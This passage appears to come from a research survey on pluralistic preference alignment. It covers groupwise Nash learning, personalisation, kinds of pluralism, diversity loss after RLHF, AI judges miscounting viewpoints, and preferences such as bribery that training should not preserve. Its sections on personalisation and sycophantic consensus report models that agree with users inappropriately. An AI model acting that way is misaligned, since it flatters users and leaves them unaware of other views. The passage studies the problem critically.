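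A model can give different groups different answers if it can tell the groups apart. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a form of Nash learning that uses information such as a user's settings or saved memories. The method guarantees each group the same distortion limit, D, that ordinary Nash learning guarantees for the population as a whole. Groups may overlap, so someone can count both as a parent and as a person over 60.

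They tested the new method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, turning each person's ratings into one simulated vote. They compared six groups, one made up of everyone and the others defined by things like age, expertise and working from home. For the worst-off group, distortion was 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, 1.12 with a coffee picked at random and 1.08 with the new method. Learning from everyone's votes together raised overall satisfaction but left several groups worse off than a random choice would have.

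Coffee is a convenient test because people can rate all the options, but it is very different from political or medical advice. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, and they had seen the data before. Their second study, on answers to "Why is the sky blue?", gave similar results, but its ratings came from an AI model playing different people.

Full personalisation treats each user as a group of one. According to the 2026 survey, most methods learn a few common patterns of preference from everyone's votes, then use a handful of a user's choices to estimate how strongly each pattern applies to them. Full personalisation is the best fix in the 80–20 example, since everyone gets the answer they prefer.

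Personalisation's main weakness on contested questions is that a user who only sees answers they agree with may never learn why others disagree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even a one-paragraph profile of the user made models inappropriately agree more often. Personalisation is therefore safer for things like length, language and level of detail than for political opinions or facts.

### One answer with several views, or several different answers

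A model can represent minority views in three ways. When users ask how to reduce inequality, it can describe several policies in every answer. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. In distributional pluralism, the model recommends a higher minimum wage to some users and job training to others, in proportion to public support for each. In steerable pluralism, the user chooses the viewpoint.

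Varying the answer from one response to the next suits creative work. When Slocum and colleagues asked their DPO model for a story about a doctor and a close relative, it kept giving the doctor the same name. Changing the doctor from story to story would solve this, without putting several doctors in one story.

A model's answers to a contested question can match the split in public opinion while each user sees only one side. If opinion is split 80–20, for example, 800 people might get one recommendation and 200 the other. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, add that a model which agrees with everyone can look diverse across its users without challenging any of them. They want models to point out disagreements in the conversation, and to change position in response to good arguments rather than the user's insistence.

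An answer that includes several views is longer and has the same risks as any other balanced answer. None of the repairs in the table produces such answers automatically, though a developer could use a model to combine the outputs of several differently trained models.

### Whether trained models cover fewer views

*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi et al., 2026) summarises earlier studies in which models trained with RLHF concentrated their probability on a few answers to survey questions and produced less varied text. The two-answer formula predicts this. But a model that always picks the same option in a survey might still mention the others when writing freely, so survey results may exaggerate the loss of other views.

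Slocum and colleagues tested open-ended answers by having each model respond 32 times to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz. An AI judge rated each response on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A model trained with α at twice β varied its position more than an ordinary DPO model.

The two models learned from the same votes, so the difference came from the training formula. However, the measure of opinion diversity is unreliable. When the researchers raised the DPO model's temperature to 1.4, its positions varied about as much as those of the model trained with the new method, but the judge scored one of its responses as "strongly agree" although much of it was gibberish. Some of the measured diversity may therefore be noise.

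AI judges also have trouble counting viewpoints. PERSPECTRA contains 3,810 short arguments for 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics. Nie and colleagues used it to test whether models could count the opinions in a passage, match arguments to opinions and tell which side a passage supported. The models tended to overcount opinions and misread concessions. For example, one argument praises Marvel's team stories before claiming that DC has better characters, and a careless reader could count this as two opinions.

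The benchmark tests how well models understand other people's arguments, so it doesn't show how many views they include in their own answers. But its results are a reason to be careful about using an AI judge to measure this, because a judge that counts too many opinions will make narrow answers look broad. It would be more reliable to ask people who hold each view whether they can find it in the answer, and to compare versions of one model from before and after preference training.

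### Disagreement that training should not preserve

Some preferences should have little or no influence on a model, however many people share them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, give the example of places where people regard bribery as a normal way to get things done. A model that faithfully represented local preferences would help them pay bribes. Kazeev and Phan argue that models should represent different values only within the limits set by competence, accuracy, honesty and respect for the law.

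This argument is persuasive for factual questions, since a false statement is false whether 80% or 20% of people believe it. It is harder to apply to the law, since some governments require models to endorse official claims. Kazeev and Phan accept that a developer facing such a rule must either obey or leave the market.

Halpern and colleagues offer a more mechanical safeguard. They show that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population and still match the votes fairly well. This could keep out extreme views, but the method measures only how unusual a view is, so a small religious community with harmless but uncommon preferences could look just as extreme as a group that wants the model to insult people.

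Other disagreement is error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters in HH-RLHF disagreed 37% of the time, and that researchers attribute much of this to random mistakes. If 20% of raters picked a worse answer because they were tired or misread it, everyone would want the model to almost never write that answer. Training that amplifies the majority then cancels out individual mistakes, as a majority vote does.

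A single vote from each person can't distinguish indifference from a real minority view. A 50–50 result could come from people who don't care either way or from two camps with strong opposing preferences. The 2026 survey describes research showing that two votes per person can be enough to tell these cases apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. People with a firm view tend to vote the same way on a similar pair of answers, while indifferent voters often switch. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel, and a voting site could record it without asking them more questions.
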